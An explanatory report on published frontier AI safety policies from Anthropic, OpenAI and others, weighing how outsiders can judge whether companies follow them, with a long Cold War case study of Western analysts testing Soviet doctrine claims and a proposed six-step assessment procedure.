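# Checking whether published frontier AI safety policies match what developers actually do

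## What have AI developers promised in their safety policies?

In a frontier safety policy, a developer of highly capable AI models states which severe risks it tests those models for and what it will do about the results. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies began as voluntary commitments and largely remain so, although a California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework of this kind. Some companies comply with such laws through a separate document, as OpenAI (2026) did in May 2026, and also keep their voluntary policy.

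These policies deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The public therefore has a stake in whether companies keep their promises, but has trouble finding out because the tests, meetings and decisions take place inside the companies, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

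### Origins

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, each agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies signed later.

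By December 2025, a year and a half after Seoul, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the safety policies they promised. The twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no framework, among them the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR does not count, because IBM's only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's covered AI that runs on its devices.

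### The parts of a policy, with one threshold followed through

Developers start a policy by choosing which risk domains it covers. The three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress until no one can oversee it. Some developers cover more. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, and Magic includes models that could copy themselves onto other computers and keep themselves running. A developer that leaves a risk off its list has promised nothing about it. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it dropped political persuasion from its framework because it did not meet the criteria, and said it would handle that risk through other rules.

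Within each domain, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must respond in some way. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross the threshold even if it is no more helpful than chatbots already on the market. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel agent without human involvement. OpenAI dated this text April 15, 2025 and was still applying the framework in September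 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated evaluations on every covered model. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also give it the best supporting software they have. The field calls this drawing-out of a model's full ability "elicitation". OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow up with what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

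The test scores go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment is reasonable because a badly built test can overstate or understate what a model can do. But it also means that outsiders can't use the published threshold and a published score to work out what OpenAI was bound to do.

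Companies promise to assess risks at different times. OpenAI ties its tests mainly to releases. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also requires extra analyses when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or uses a significantly riskier one internally.

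If the committee finds that a model has reached High in biology, OpenAI has promised two kinds of safeguard. The first is security for the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. The second is protection against misuse, which must be in place before OpenAI gives outsiders access. This could mean training the model to refuse, monitoring for users who get round the refusals, or restricting access to people OpenAI trusts. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the committee judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in an appendix but warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

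OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High capability until its safeguards are sufficient. If a model reaches Critical capability in biology, OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The policy includes an exception that allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones. To use it, OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

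Developers promise safeguards more often than they promise to stop. METR found that all twelve policies include some kind of deployment safeguard, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which is a weakness because every later step depends on the test. These figures show whether a policy contains a commitment, not how strong it is. They also predate February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to commit to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

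All twelve policies include some accountability measures and a procedure for revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's framework is also due for revision. In August 2026, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than the current text provides.

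### Who judges the result

OpenAI employees make the decisions at nearly every step above. The company writes the thresholds, designs or picks the tests, runs them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and "when available and feasible".

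Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer much of the authority over its safety policy. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models under it, and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. As checks on the officer, staff can report suspected breaches to someone else, at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and about once a year the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

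AI companies had ordinary reasons to administer their own safety policies. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies could have run the tests, and businesses normally administer the rules they set for themselves. But a company deciding whether its most valuable product is too dangerous to sell has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its policy, which says the best arrangement would probably have third parties determine whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

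### Compliance, adequacy and authenticity

Arguments about these policies tend to confuse three questions. Compliance is whether the company did what the version in force at the time required. Adequacy is whether following the policy would keep risk acceptably low. Authenticity is whether the policy actually shapes the company's decisions, including when following it puts the company at a disadvantage.

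In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before it answers. Both were lapses in compliance. The three-day delay is very unlikely to have affected safety. The weak elicitation might have, since it can make a dangerous model look harmless, though Anthropic judged that risk to be low. We can learn very little about authenticity from these lapses, because a company could easily miss a deadline by three days and admit it whether or not it took its policy seriously.

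Adequacy is the hardest of the three to settle because, as METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison, there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable and no clear framework for deciding. A company can therefore comply fully with a policy that allows far too much risk. Anthropic's yearly outside review would not catch this, since the company limits the review to procedure and excludes substantive outcomes.

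A developer can comply with its safety policy without being sincerely committed to it, and the difference is hard to see until the policy requires the developer to give something up. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, its framework had until then required tests and paperwork but had given the company little reason to hold anything back. A sincere company and a cynical one would have behaved in much the same way, so even a spotless compliance record from those years would not be evidence of sincerity. Western analysts of the Soviet Union had a similar problem in separating declared doctrine, which is what a state says about how it would use force, from operational doctrine, which is what its plans, training and equipment prepare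 it to do. In peacetime the two can differ for years without anyone having to choose between them.

### Four ways a promise can fail

Take an imaginary company that promises to test every new model for biological-weapons risk before release. It could let the public down in any of these ways:

- It breaks the text: it releases a model on Monday and runs the tests on Thursday.
- It reads the text narrowly: it calls the model an update, so that there is no "new model" to test.
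- It rewrites the text: a week before the launch, it changes "before release" to "within ninety days of release".
- It makes the text too vague to break: it promises from the start to test only "where appropriate".

Only the company that released on Monday has failed to comply. The other three complied with the exact wording of the policy in force, so compliance alone is a poor guide to whether a policy is meaningful.

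Real policies leave room for each kind of failure. A developer can read its policy narrowly wherever someone has to decide what the policy covers. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that its existing safeguards reports do not already address, and its Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Some discretion is necessary because no drafter can foresee every model, but outsiders will learn how the group used it only if OpenAI tells them.

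It is much easier to see when a developer rewrites its policy. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, with the changes marked in most of the later ones. But readers can't tell from the text why a policy changed. After missing its three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that rushed tests were worse. That may well be true, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient could have given the same reason.

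Outside readers most often complain that the policies are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says of the misuse safeguards for High models that the directions are fine, but it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. In an even vaguer passage, quoted by METR, xAI describes the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see how the company could violate that.

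Anthropic says that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a precise rule that turns out to be wrong can be worse than a loose one. But this cannot explain all the weaknesses in developers' policies. On the overall scale used in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median.

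## How did Western analysts test whether Soviet doctrine had really changed?

In the late 1980s, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said that his country's military doctrine was defensive and that it would keep only the forces it needed for a "reasonable, sufficient defense". NATO governments had good reason to doubt him, because the Soviet army had more than 10,000 tanks in Eastern Europe and its war plans called for a fast advance through West Germany. NATO could save money and negotiate if Gorbachev meant what he said, but relaxing would make it easier to attack or bully if he didn't.

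Congress and the US intelligence agencies studied this question from 1988 to 1990. Their reports, most of them secret at the time, record what evidence they asked for, what they received, and how they argued over it. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers and officials explained some of what the Americans had misread.

### The two sides of Soviet doctrine

In Moscow, "doctrine" formally meant state policy approved at the top, and it had two parts. The Party leadership was responsible for the political part, which described the setting in which a war might happen, such as who the enemy would be and whether anyone could win. The military-technical part guided how the armed forces planned and conducted combat, and was mainly the work of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. The CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), an estimate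 that several US agencies produced together, gives these definitions in a footnote. In principle, the political part governed the military-technical part.

In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader at the time, had been saying since 1977 that the country did not seek military superiority, that its doctrine was defensive, and that nobody could win a nuclear war. Edward Warner, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, told Congress in 1988 that the pledge and these statements belonged to the political part of Soviet doctrine. A government can make such a pledge without moving a division, scrapping a missile or rewriting a training manual. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet Military* (1988), the Soviet military kept its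 offensive plans and its threatening deployments throughout.

The manuals seem not to have changed. James Blackwell, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, reviewed the declassified record of both sides' nuclear exercises. His paper *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* (2020) quotes a US intelligence report from June 1983, a year after the pledge, which found Soviet doctrine on nuclear strikes unchanged since the 1960s. In the typical exercise, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) detected NATO preparing a nuclear attack and launched its own first. That is hard to reconcile with a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, even if NATO was about to attack.

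Gorbachev's "reasonable sufficiency" could have been another slogan of the same kind. Stephen Meyer, a political scientist at MIT, told Congress that it was not a blueprint for building forces. He thought Gorbachev was using it politically, to take control of the defense budget back from the generals. The generals responded by adopting the phrase, which Meyer called a classic Soviet way of arguing: "you use the other guy's words, but you redefine them."

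Civilian reformers and military leaders in Moscow all called Soviet doctrine defensive, but they disagreed about what forces it required. An analyst who went by the declarations alone would have missed that disagreement. The reformers said that a sufficient force was one that could carry out only defensive tasks. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, said that the level of the threat should determine what was sufficient, and he described a NATO ready to launch a surprise attack through the whole depth of Soviet territory. On that view, the Soviet Union had no great surplus of tanks. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, wrote that after repelling an attack Soviet troops must be able to mount "a decisive offensive".

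### The hearings of July 1988

The Defense Policy Panel of the House Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings on the subject in July 1988. Three of the seven witnesses came from the government: Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA; the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service; and a State Department intelligence official. The other four were Warner, Meyer, Phillip Karber of the defense contractor BDM, and Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia.

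The panel asked analysts what concrete changes in Soviet military behavior they could trace to Gorbachev's reforms, and what changes would convince them that the reforms had taken hold. The second question was more useful because answering it meant committing to a standard before the evidence came in.

On the first question, none of the witnesses could find evidence that Gorbachev's drive to cut back had significantly changed what the Soviet military bought, where it deployed its forces or how it trained them. Preliminary intelligence estimates showed Soviet military spending growing by about 3 percent in both 1986 and 1987, almost double the rate of the preceding years. Yet a week before the panel reported, General Vitaly Shabanov, who was in charge of buying weapons, told an interviewer that spending had fallen in line with the new defensive strategy.

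If the estimates were right, Shabanov's claim was false. But they were weaker evidence about whether Gorbachev sincerely wanted reform, because the budget in his third year would have been much the same either way. Several witnesses pointed out that the spending followed a five-year plan that predated him, and that some of it covered the start-up costs of new missiles. Meyer added that the Soviet army tried out new methods in interior districts, studied the results, and then took many years to rewrite its manuals and retrain its units. He thought it unreasonable to expect visible effects so soon.

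Akhromeyev had visited the United States that month and told American officials to "watch our exercises" for signs of a more defensive posture. They were already doing so. Karber said that the share of time Warsaw Pact forces spent practicing defense had roughly doubled, to nearly half, and other witnesses reported a smaller increase. Few of the witnesses thought the increase meant much. In one recent exercise, half of the Pact's front line defended while the other half tried to encircle the enemy. NATO had also grown stronger during the 1980s, so a competent Soviet general would have practiced defense more whatever his government intended.

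NATO's exercises also mixed attack and defense, and officers on both sides believed that a good defense included a counteroffensive. The panel thought that only an extreme pattern would be informative, such as an army that hardly ever practiced defense, or one like Switzerland's that practiced little else.

Readiness was just as hard to interpret. Karber estimated that Soviet units in Europe were at about 80 percent of their wartime strength, 10 to 15 percent lower than in the 1970s, and a few witnesses took this as a sign that Moscow was no longer preparing for a sudden attack. Others noticed that the number of soldiers had hardly changed. The Soviet army had added equipment and enlarged its planned wartime force, so about the same number of soldiers made up a smaller share of that force.

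Even so, the panel concluded that Gorbachev's reform agenda "appears genuine". It was impressed by his withdrawal from Afghanistan and by his arms control policy, which accepted on-site inspections and the principle that the side with more weapons should cut more. It also thought he had a strong motive, because the CIA and the DIA estimated that defense took 15 to 17 percent of Soviet national output, and he could not modernize the economy without diverting some of that spending. The panel was therefore fairly confident about what Gorbachev wanted, but it had no evidence that the army was carrying it out.

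### The failure to agree on a test

The witnesses' answers to the second question varied widely. Karber said he would believe the Soviets were "really serious" when he saw half their forces, about 13 divisions, leave Eastern Europe. Others would have accepted the withdrawal of two armies from the central front, a freeze on defense spending, or a 25 percent cut in the armed forces. Snyder wanted market reforms that ended the military's first claim on resources. Warner asked for "reduction and restructuring of a serious nature" but did not say what would count as serious.

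Some analysts changed their tests when pressed. Karber later said that even if the Soviets cut their army in half, they would remain a significant threat to Central Europe as long as they kept strong forces there, whatever their doctrine. A few witnesses went further and argued that any step Gorbachev took alone was almost by definition militarily insignificant, because he lacked the political strength to take a significant one unless the West gave something in return. If they were right, no step he took alone could count as evidence that doctrine had changed.

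The House Armed Services Committee's panel attributed this confusion to a deeper disagreement about what a defensive army would look like. Karber doubted that there was such an army. Snyder had a fairly definite picture of one, with fortifications, too little armor and heavy artillery to break through the other side's fortifications, and aircraft suited to air defense rather than deep strikes. Others suggested moving supply dumps to the rear and giving up the bridging equipment that an advancing army needs to cross rivers. The panel also worried about fairness, because NATO was planning deep strikes of its own, and demanding that the Warsaw Pact alone adopt a purely defensive posture would set a standard that it could not meet.

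The panel named three areas to watch: arms control talks on conventional forces, unilateral cuts, and restructuring. It expected little from unilateral cuts because it judged that deep ones were probably too risky for Gorbachev. Nikita Khrushchev had cut the Soviet military by almost 40 percent a generation earlier, and later Soviet accounts of his fall included the charge that he had endangered the country. The panel suggested looking instead for smaller savings in less important places, such as the Far East.

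### The December announcement

On December 7, 1988, four months after the panel's report, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without waiting for the West to act. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. In all, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave Eastern Europe. The number of tanks later rose to 5,300, half of those the Soviets kept there. Units that specialized in assault landings and river crossings would also leave. In January he announced a 14.2 percent cut in defense spending over two years.

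Analysts could now have checked Gorbachev's announcement against the tests witnesses had proposed in July. It would pass some and fail others. The spending cut, if it happened, would go well beyond the freeze set as one test. The manpower cut was nearly 10 percent, far short of the 25 percent in another, and the six divisions were fewer than half of the 13 in Karber's. But the cuts included some of the things an attacker needs most, and the panel had thought Gorbachev was in no position to make them.

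In their February 1989 estimate, the CIA and other US intelligence agencies wrote that Gorbachev's decisions had forced "a dramatic alteration" in their forecast. They now expected the most significant changes in Soviet conventional forces since Khrushchev. One of their arguments was that withdrawing the six tank divisions would have been enough if Gorbachev had wanted only a propaganda effect, but he had offered to give up much more.

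The agencies were cautious about how far the change went. Few Soviet forces had left Eastern Europe yet. The agencies had seen no major weapons program slow down because of Gorbachev's economic plans, and no clear change in Soviet doctrine for fighting a nuclear war. They also expected the Soviet army to still prefer the offensive in wartime. They wrote that if nuclear doctrine really was changing, evidence should appear in the structure of Soviet nuclear forces by the mid-to-late 1990s, a prediction that could be proved wrong but would take years to check.

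The director of the DIA dissented. He thought further large unilateral cuts were less likely than the majority implied, and he saw "reasonable sufficiency" mainly as a way to prepare the ground for arms proposals, raise Western hopes and weaken support for modernizing NATO's forces. If Gorbachev had not met his minimum goals by the mid-1990s, the director expected the Soviets to return to their traditional buildup, despite the expense. He wrote that what had stayed the same mattered as much for US defense planning as what had changed.

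The majority accepted that Gorbachev wanted to influence the West, and thought that slowing NATO's modernization was probably worth more to him than the money he would save directly from the troop cuts. A leader can make a real cut partly to impress an adversary, so evidence that he hoped to impress NATO did not settle whether he would remove the tanks. The dispute was mostly about what he would do next, and the DIA's caution about that was reasonable in February 1989.

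In April the agencies produced a broader estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989). The council, which coordinates the agencies' joint judgments, recorded a split over the long term. Some analysts saw the new policies as largely tactical, a breathing space for a state whose hostility to capitalism would endure. Others believed that Gorbachev was rethinking Soviet interests and ideology. The council then listed what it would watch for over the next two to three years:

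- Soviet acceptance of real liberalization in Eastern Europe.
- Full implementation of the announced force reductions.
- Substantial conversion of the defense industry to civilian production.

This was a better list than the House panel got from its witnesses, because it named events that would or wouldn't happen within a fixed time. Some items separated the two camps better than others. A Soviet Union that wanted only a breathing space might well have carried out the promised cuts, which saved money and which it could later reverse, but it would have been much less willing to let its allies go.

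### Comparing promises with withdrawals

By the autumn of 1989, analysts could count Soviet withdrawals. They reported the results that October in the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a secret memorandum that the CIA and the DIA helped coordinate. Its figures for Eastern Europe appear below.

| Soviet forces in Eastern Europe | Cut announced for January 1991 | Soviet claims, August 1, 1989 | US assessment, September 1, 1989 | Share of announced cut completed |
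|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Tanks | 5,300 | 2,700–3,100 | 2,700–2,800 | 51–53% |
| Artillery pieces | Unspecified | 690–700 | 36 | No figure |
| Combat aircraft | 260–321 | 120–162 | 180 | 56–69% |
| Air assault units | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| River-crossing units | 7 | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| Troops | 50,000 | 31,800 | No figure | No figure |

The Soviet and American figures for tanks nearly agree, and the Americans counted more departed aircraft than the Soviets had claimed. The artillery figures differ widely. Soviet spokesmen said that about 700 guns had gone, but US analysts could find only 36 rocket launchers, seen on railcars apparently leaving East Germany. Part of the gap may come from Soviet totals that included guns from Mongolia. But the analysts also believed that the Soviets had kept most of the departing divisions' artillery and were giving it to the divisions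 that stayed, where artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24. Gorbachev's speech had promised no specific cut in artillery in Eastern Europe, so this broke no promise, but the spokesmen's figure was misleading.

Progress was slower across the whole region from the Atlantic to the Urals, where the analysts counted 1,600 of the promised 10,000 tanks and 530 of the promised 800 combat aircraft removed from the force.

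Akhromeyev said in January 1989 that all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe would be destroyed. Two days later Gorbachev said that half of the 10,000 would be destroyed and the rest converted to civilian use. In May the new Chief of the General Staff reserved the option of keeping some of the equipment, and in July Yazov admitted that some of the tanks were being used to upgrade units inside the Soviet Union. The National Intelligence Council found that the tanks leaving Eastern Europe were replacing older models at home, some from the 1950s, rather than being destroyed.

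The analysts treated this leniently. They measured the withdrawal against Gorbachev's December speech, which had not said that the tanks would be destroyed, and wrote that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense and was what they would have expected if Soviet officials had not kept adding to the promise. NATO was safer either way, because a tank in storage beyond the Urals can't take part in a surprise attack on West Germany. But I think anyone deciding whether to trust the next Soviet statement about tanks should have counted the January statements against it.

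The analysts also judged that the force that stayed behind would be weaker, even though it was gaining guns and might eventually need some 2,000 more armored troop carriers. The Soviets were cutting their divisions in Eastern Europe from 30 to 24, and the remaining divisions were losing tanks. Even a large addition of infantry could not fully make up for those losses. The smaller force would be best suited to defense, though it could still mount limited attacks.

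In a separate memorandum that September, the CIA and its partners estimated how the cuts would affect warning time. They had expected to give NATO four to five weeks' notice of a full-scale attack, and they expected this to rise to 40 to 50 days once the cuts were complete. This may have been the most useful estimate anyone produced, because it didn't depend on whether Gorbachev was sincere. If he changed his mind or someone replaced him, NATO would have more time to notice.

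By April 1990 the analysts were calling the cuts, together with Soviet arms control proposals, "convincing indicators" that Moscow intended to reduce its military burden, and found them consistent with a move toward a defensive doctrine. By then Moscow had let Communist rule collapse across much of Eastern Europe. It had also agreed to take all its troops out of Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991, which raised the withdrawal to at least 11 divisions, close to Karber's 13. The analysts thought the political upheaval had reduced the threat even more than the withdrawals had, because Soviet planners could no longer count on their allies' armies or on safe passage through their territory.

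### What the analysts had misread

John Hines, a US Army officer who had spent about nine years among Washington's Soviet analysts, began interviewing former Soviet officials in Moscow in 1990. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares their accounts with declassified US estimates and the recollections of senior American officials. It shows how American analysts inferred Soviet intentions in the twenty years before Gorbachev took power, but it cannot be used to assess the judgments of 1988 to 1990.

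Hines interviewed generals, missile specialists, military analysts and Party officials, many of them repeatedly over several years. Where he could, he asked them all the same questions, saw them separately, and didn't tell them what the others had said. He checked their answers against the General Staff's restricted journal and against lectures that an Afghan colonel had copied down at its academy in the 1970s. The method has limits, several of which Hines admits. People misremember, protect their old institutions and flatter themselves, and the archives he might have used to check their accounts were largely closed to him for the years after 1963. Officers of a defeated power also had some reason to describe their old plans as defensive.

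He found that most American observers had understood the basics of Soviet nuclear doctrine but had, in some cases, seriously misjudged Soviet intentions. Hines and two colleagues wrote a parallel version of the study for the Pentagon. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes that version's main criticism, that US analysts tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. They did so partly because they judged intentions by the size of the arsenal. Former officials told the interviewers that the defense industry had delivered more weapons than the armed services asked for, and that its managers resisted cuts because cuts would put people out of work. Some missiles that Washington took as preparation for war may therefore have been built more because factories needed orders. Andrew Marshall,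 whose Pentagon office sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had been so powerful.

Soviet analysts made a similar mistake. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and had little protection. They concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike, because they were unlikely to survive a Soviet one.

Some American errors understated the Soviet threat rather than exaggerating it. According to Burr and Savranskaya, US officials came to play down the chance of a preemptive Soviet strike, which Soviet leaders had not ruled out. In a crisis, this could have led Washington to take a step that set off the attack it thought unlikely.

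Hines blames much of this on the way analysts argued. He writes that most of them already had a clear picture of Soviet intentions and searched the evidence for signs of it. A minority explained nearly everything the Soviets did as a reaction to NATO. Much of the evidence was ambiguous, and both camps attacked people who said so more fiercely than they attacked each other. These disputes also affected Hines's own work. In the early 1980s, to counter the belief that the Soviet army would use nuclear weapons almost casually, he argued that it was looking for ways to win a European war without them. Some officials took him to mean that the Soviets were preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

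The exercises present the opposite problem, because analysts had fairly clear evidence of operational doctrine and some set it aside. Blackwell reports that in each of nine exercises US intelligence observed between 1961 and 1970, the Warsaw Pact started using nuclear weapons at the same point as NATO, usually within the first two days of fighting. Some American analysts still persuaded themselves that the Soviets would not do this in a real war.

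Blackwell traces the disagreement to two ways of reasoning. DIA analysts started from what they observed and assumed that an army would fight as it trained. CIA analysts started from what a Soviet campaign could realistically achieve. They doubted that the Soviets had the supplies or could mobilize fast enough to fight as they trained, and thought that deterrence should hold them back anyway. In 1973 the two agencies issued a joint paper that left out the dispute, so its readers could not tell that the agencies disagreed.

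Blackwell thinks the second group explained away good evidence. Hines still believed after his interviews that the Soviets had been unlikely to start a nuclear exchange at any level, whatever they practiced. The General Staff had rehearsed nuclear war many times, but Brezhnev, who would have had to order it, was plainly not ready to. General Andrian Danilevich, one of Hines's sources, described a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defense minister several times whether this was really just an exercise.

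There was no war, so nobody can say for certain which group was right. The exercises were good evidence of what Soviet forces had prepared to do, but much weaker evidence of what their leaders would have ordered. Hines suspected that the leaders preferred to leave the matter open, because they could then claim a policy of no first use while the military kept preparing to strike first.

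## How can the same methods be applied to an AI company?

The witnesses at the 1988 hearings knew a great deal about the Soviet army, but they had never agreed on what evidence would change their minds. Arguments about AI companies often have the same problem. One side cites a long safety policy and the other a missed deadline, but neither has said in advance what would count against its view. Intelligence analysts and political scientists have developed tools for this problem. Using them on AI companies is not an established practice, but they work reasonably well when applied to a limit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set in August 2025 and exceeded within about a week.

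### Tools for judging what someone declares

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst writes down every serious explanation, lists the evidence, and asks how well each item fits each explanation. Evidence is diagnostic if it fits some explanations much better than others. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the analyst choose, however striking it is. One example is the Soviet defense budget of 1987, which followed a plan that predated Gorbachev. Heuer also told analysts to look hardest for evidence against each explanation, since people tend to notice whatever supports the one they favor.

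The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which are statements or gestures whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, from indices, which an observer believes are tied to what the actor wants or can do. A liar can send a signal as easily as an honest person can, but an index is harder to fake. An AI company's announcement that safety comes first is a signal. The share of its computing power that it gives to safety work is closer to an index, because managers had to take that computing power away from something else. Indices can still mislead, since an actor who knows what observers are watching can stage it, so Akhromeyev's invitation to "watch our exercises" was a reason to trust the exercises a little less.

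James Fearon, another political scientist, described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops to a border. It can also tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon. An AI company sinks costs when it builds expensive security before its customers ask for any. It ties its hands when it publishes a promise precise enough for outsiders to tell if the company breaks it, but only if someone checks and the company suffers for being caught. Either kind of signal must also be one that an insincere company would be unlikely to send. A glossy safety report fails this test because a rich company can afford one whatever it intends.

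US intelligence agencies have written rules for presenting such judgments. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces them to a law Congress passed after the agencies' faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain what they are unsure of, consider alternatives, and separate information from assumptions and judgments. In one of McMahon's examples, a surveillance team watches a driver run red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. Those are facts, but "the subject drove evasively" is a judgment, and a reader should be able to see how the analyst reached it.

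American analysts also separate how likely something is from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on the quality of the evidence. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who has read two newspaper articles about an AI company might reasonably judge, with low confidence, that the company is probably ignoring its policy.

### Four explanations for a safety policy

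There are at least four explanations for the policy that an AI company publishes:

- **Governing.** The policy governs decisions, and the company follows it even when that costs time or money.
- **Fair-weather.** The company follows the policy when that is cheap and finds a way round it when it isn't.
- **For show.** The company wrote the policy mainly for outsiders, such as regulators, customers and journalists. It makes its decisions on other grounds.
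- **Overreaching.** The company means what it wrote but cannot carry it out, perhaps because it has too few safety staff or because its tests don't work.

A policy that governs a company's decisions looks the same as one the company follows only when convenient, until the policy conflicts with the company's commercial interests. An analyst who wants to tell them apart should therefore look only at the few occasions when such a conflict arose.

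An overreaching policy is hard to tell from a for-show one when a company first breaks it, because a missed test looks the same from outside whether the testers were overworked or nobody cared. The company's response is more informative. A company that meant its promise should admit the failure without much prompting and put resources into preventing another, while one whose policy is for show has little reason to do either unless someone notices.

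People in the same company may also view a policy differently. The researchers who drafted it may believe all of it while the executives regard it as public relations, much as Gorbachev and the General Staff meant different things by "sufficiency". A company may also take its rules on biological weapons seriously but neglect others. It is therefore safer to test each commitment separately than to judge the policy as a whole.

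### A procedure

An outsider can put these tools together in six steps.

1. Fix the text that was in force on the date of the decision, and save a copy. A later version may be stricter or looser.
2. Extract the commitments that the company could visibly break, along with any exceptions to them. "We take safety seriously" isn't one.
3. Name the indicators in advance. For each explanation, write down what the company should do if it is true, and what would change your mind.
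4. Collect the evidence and trace each item to its origin. Three articles based on the same company document are one piece of evidence.
5. Weigh each item by asking how likely it would be under each explanation.
6. State the conclusion, how likely it is, and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

The third step does the most to prevent hindsight bias, and it is the easiest to skip. Once a company has broken a rule, almost anyone can explain why that rule was the one to watch. An analyst applying the procedure to a past case should therefore use only indicators that a reader could have named from the policy's text on the day the company published it.

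### Weighing evidence with numbers

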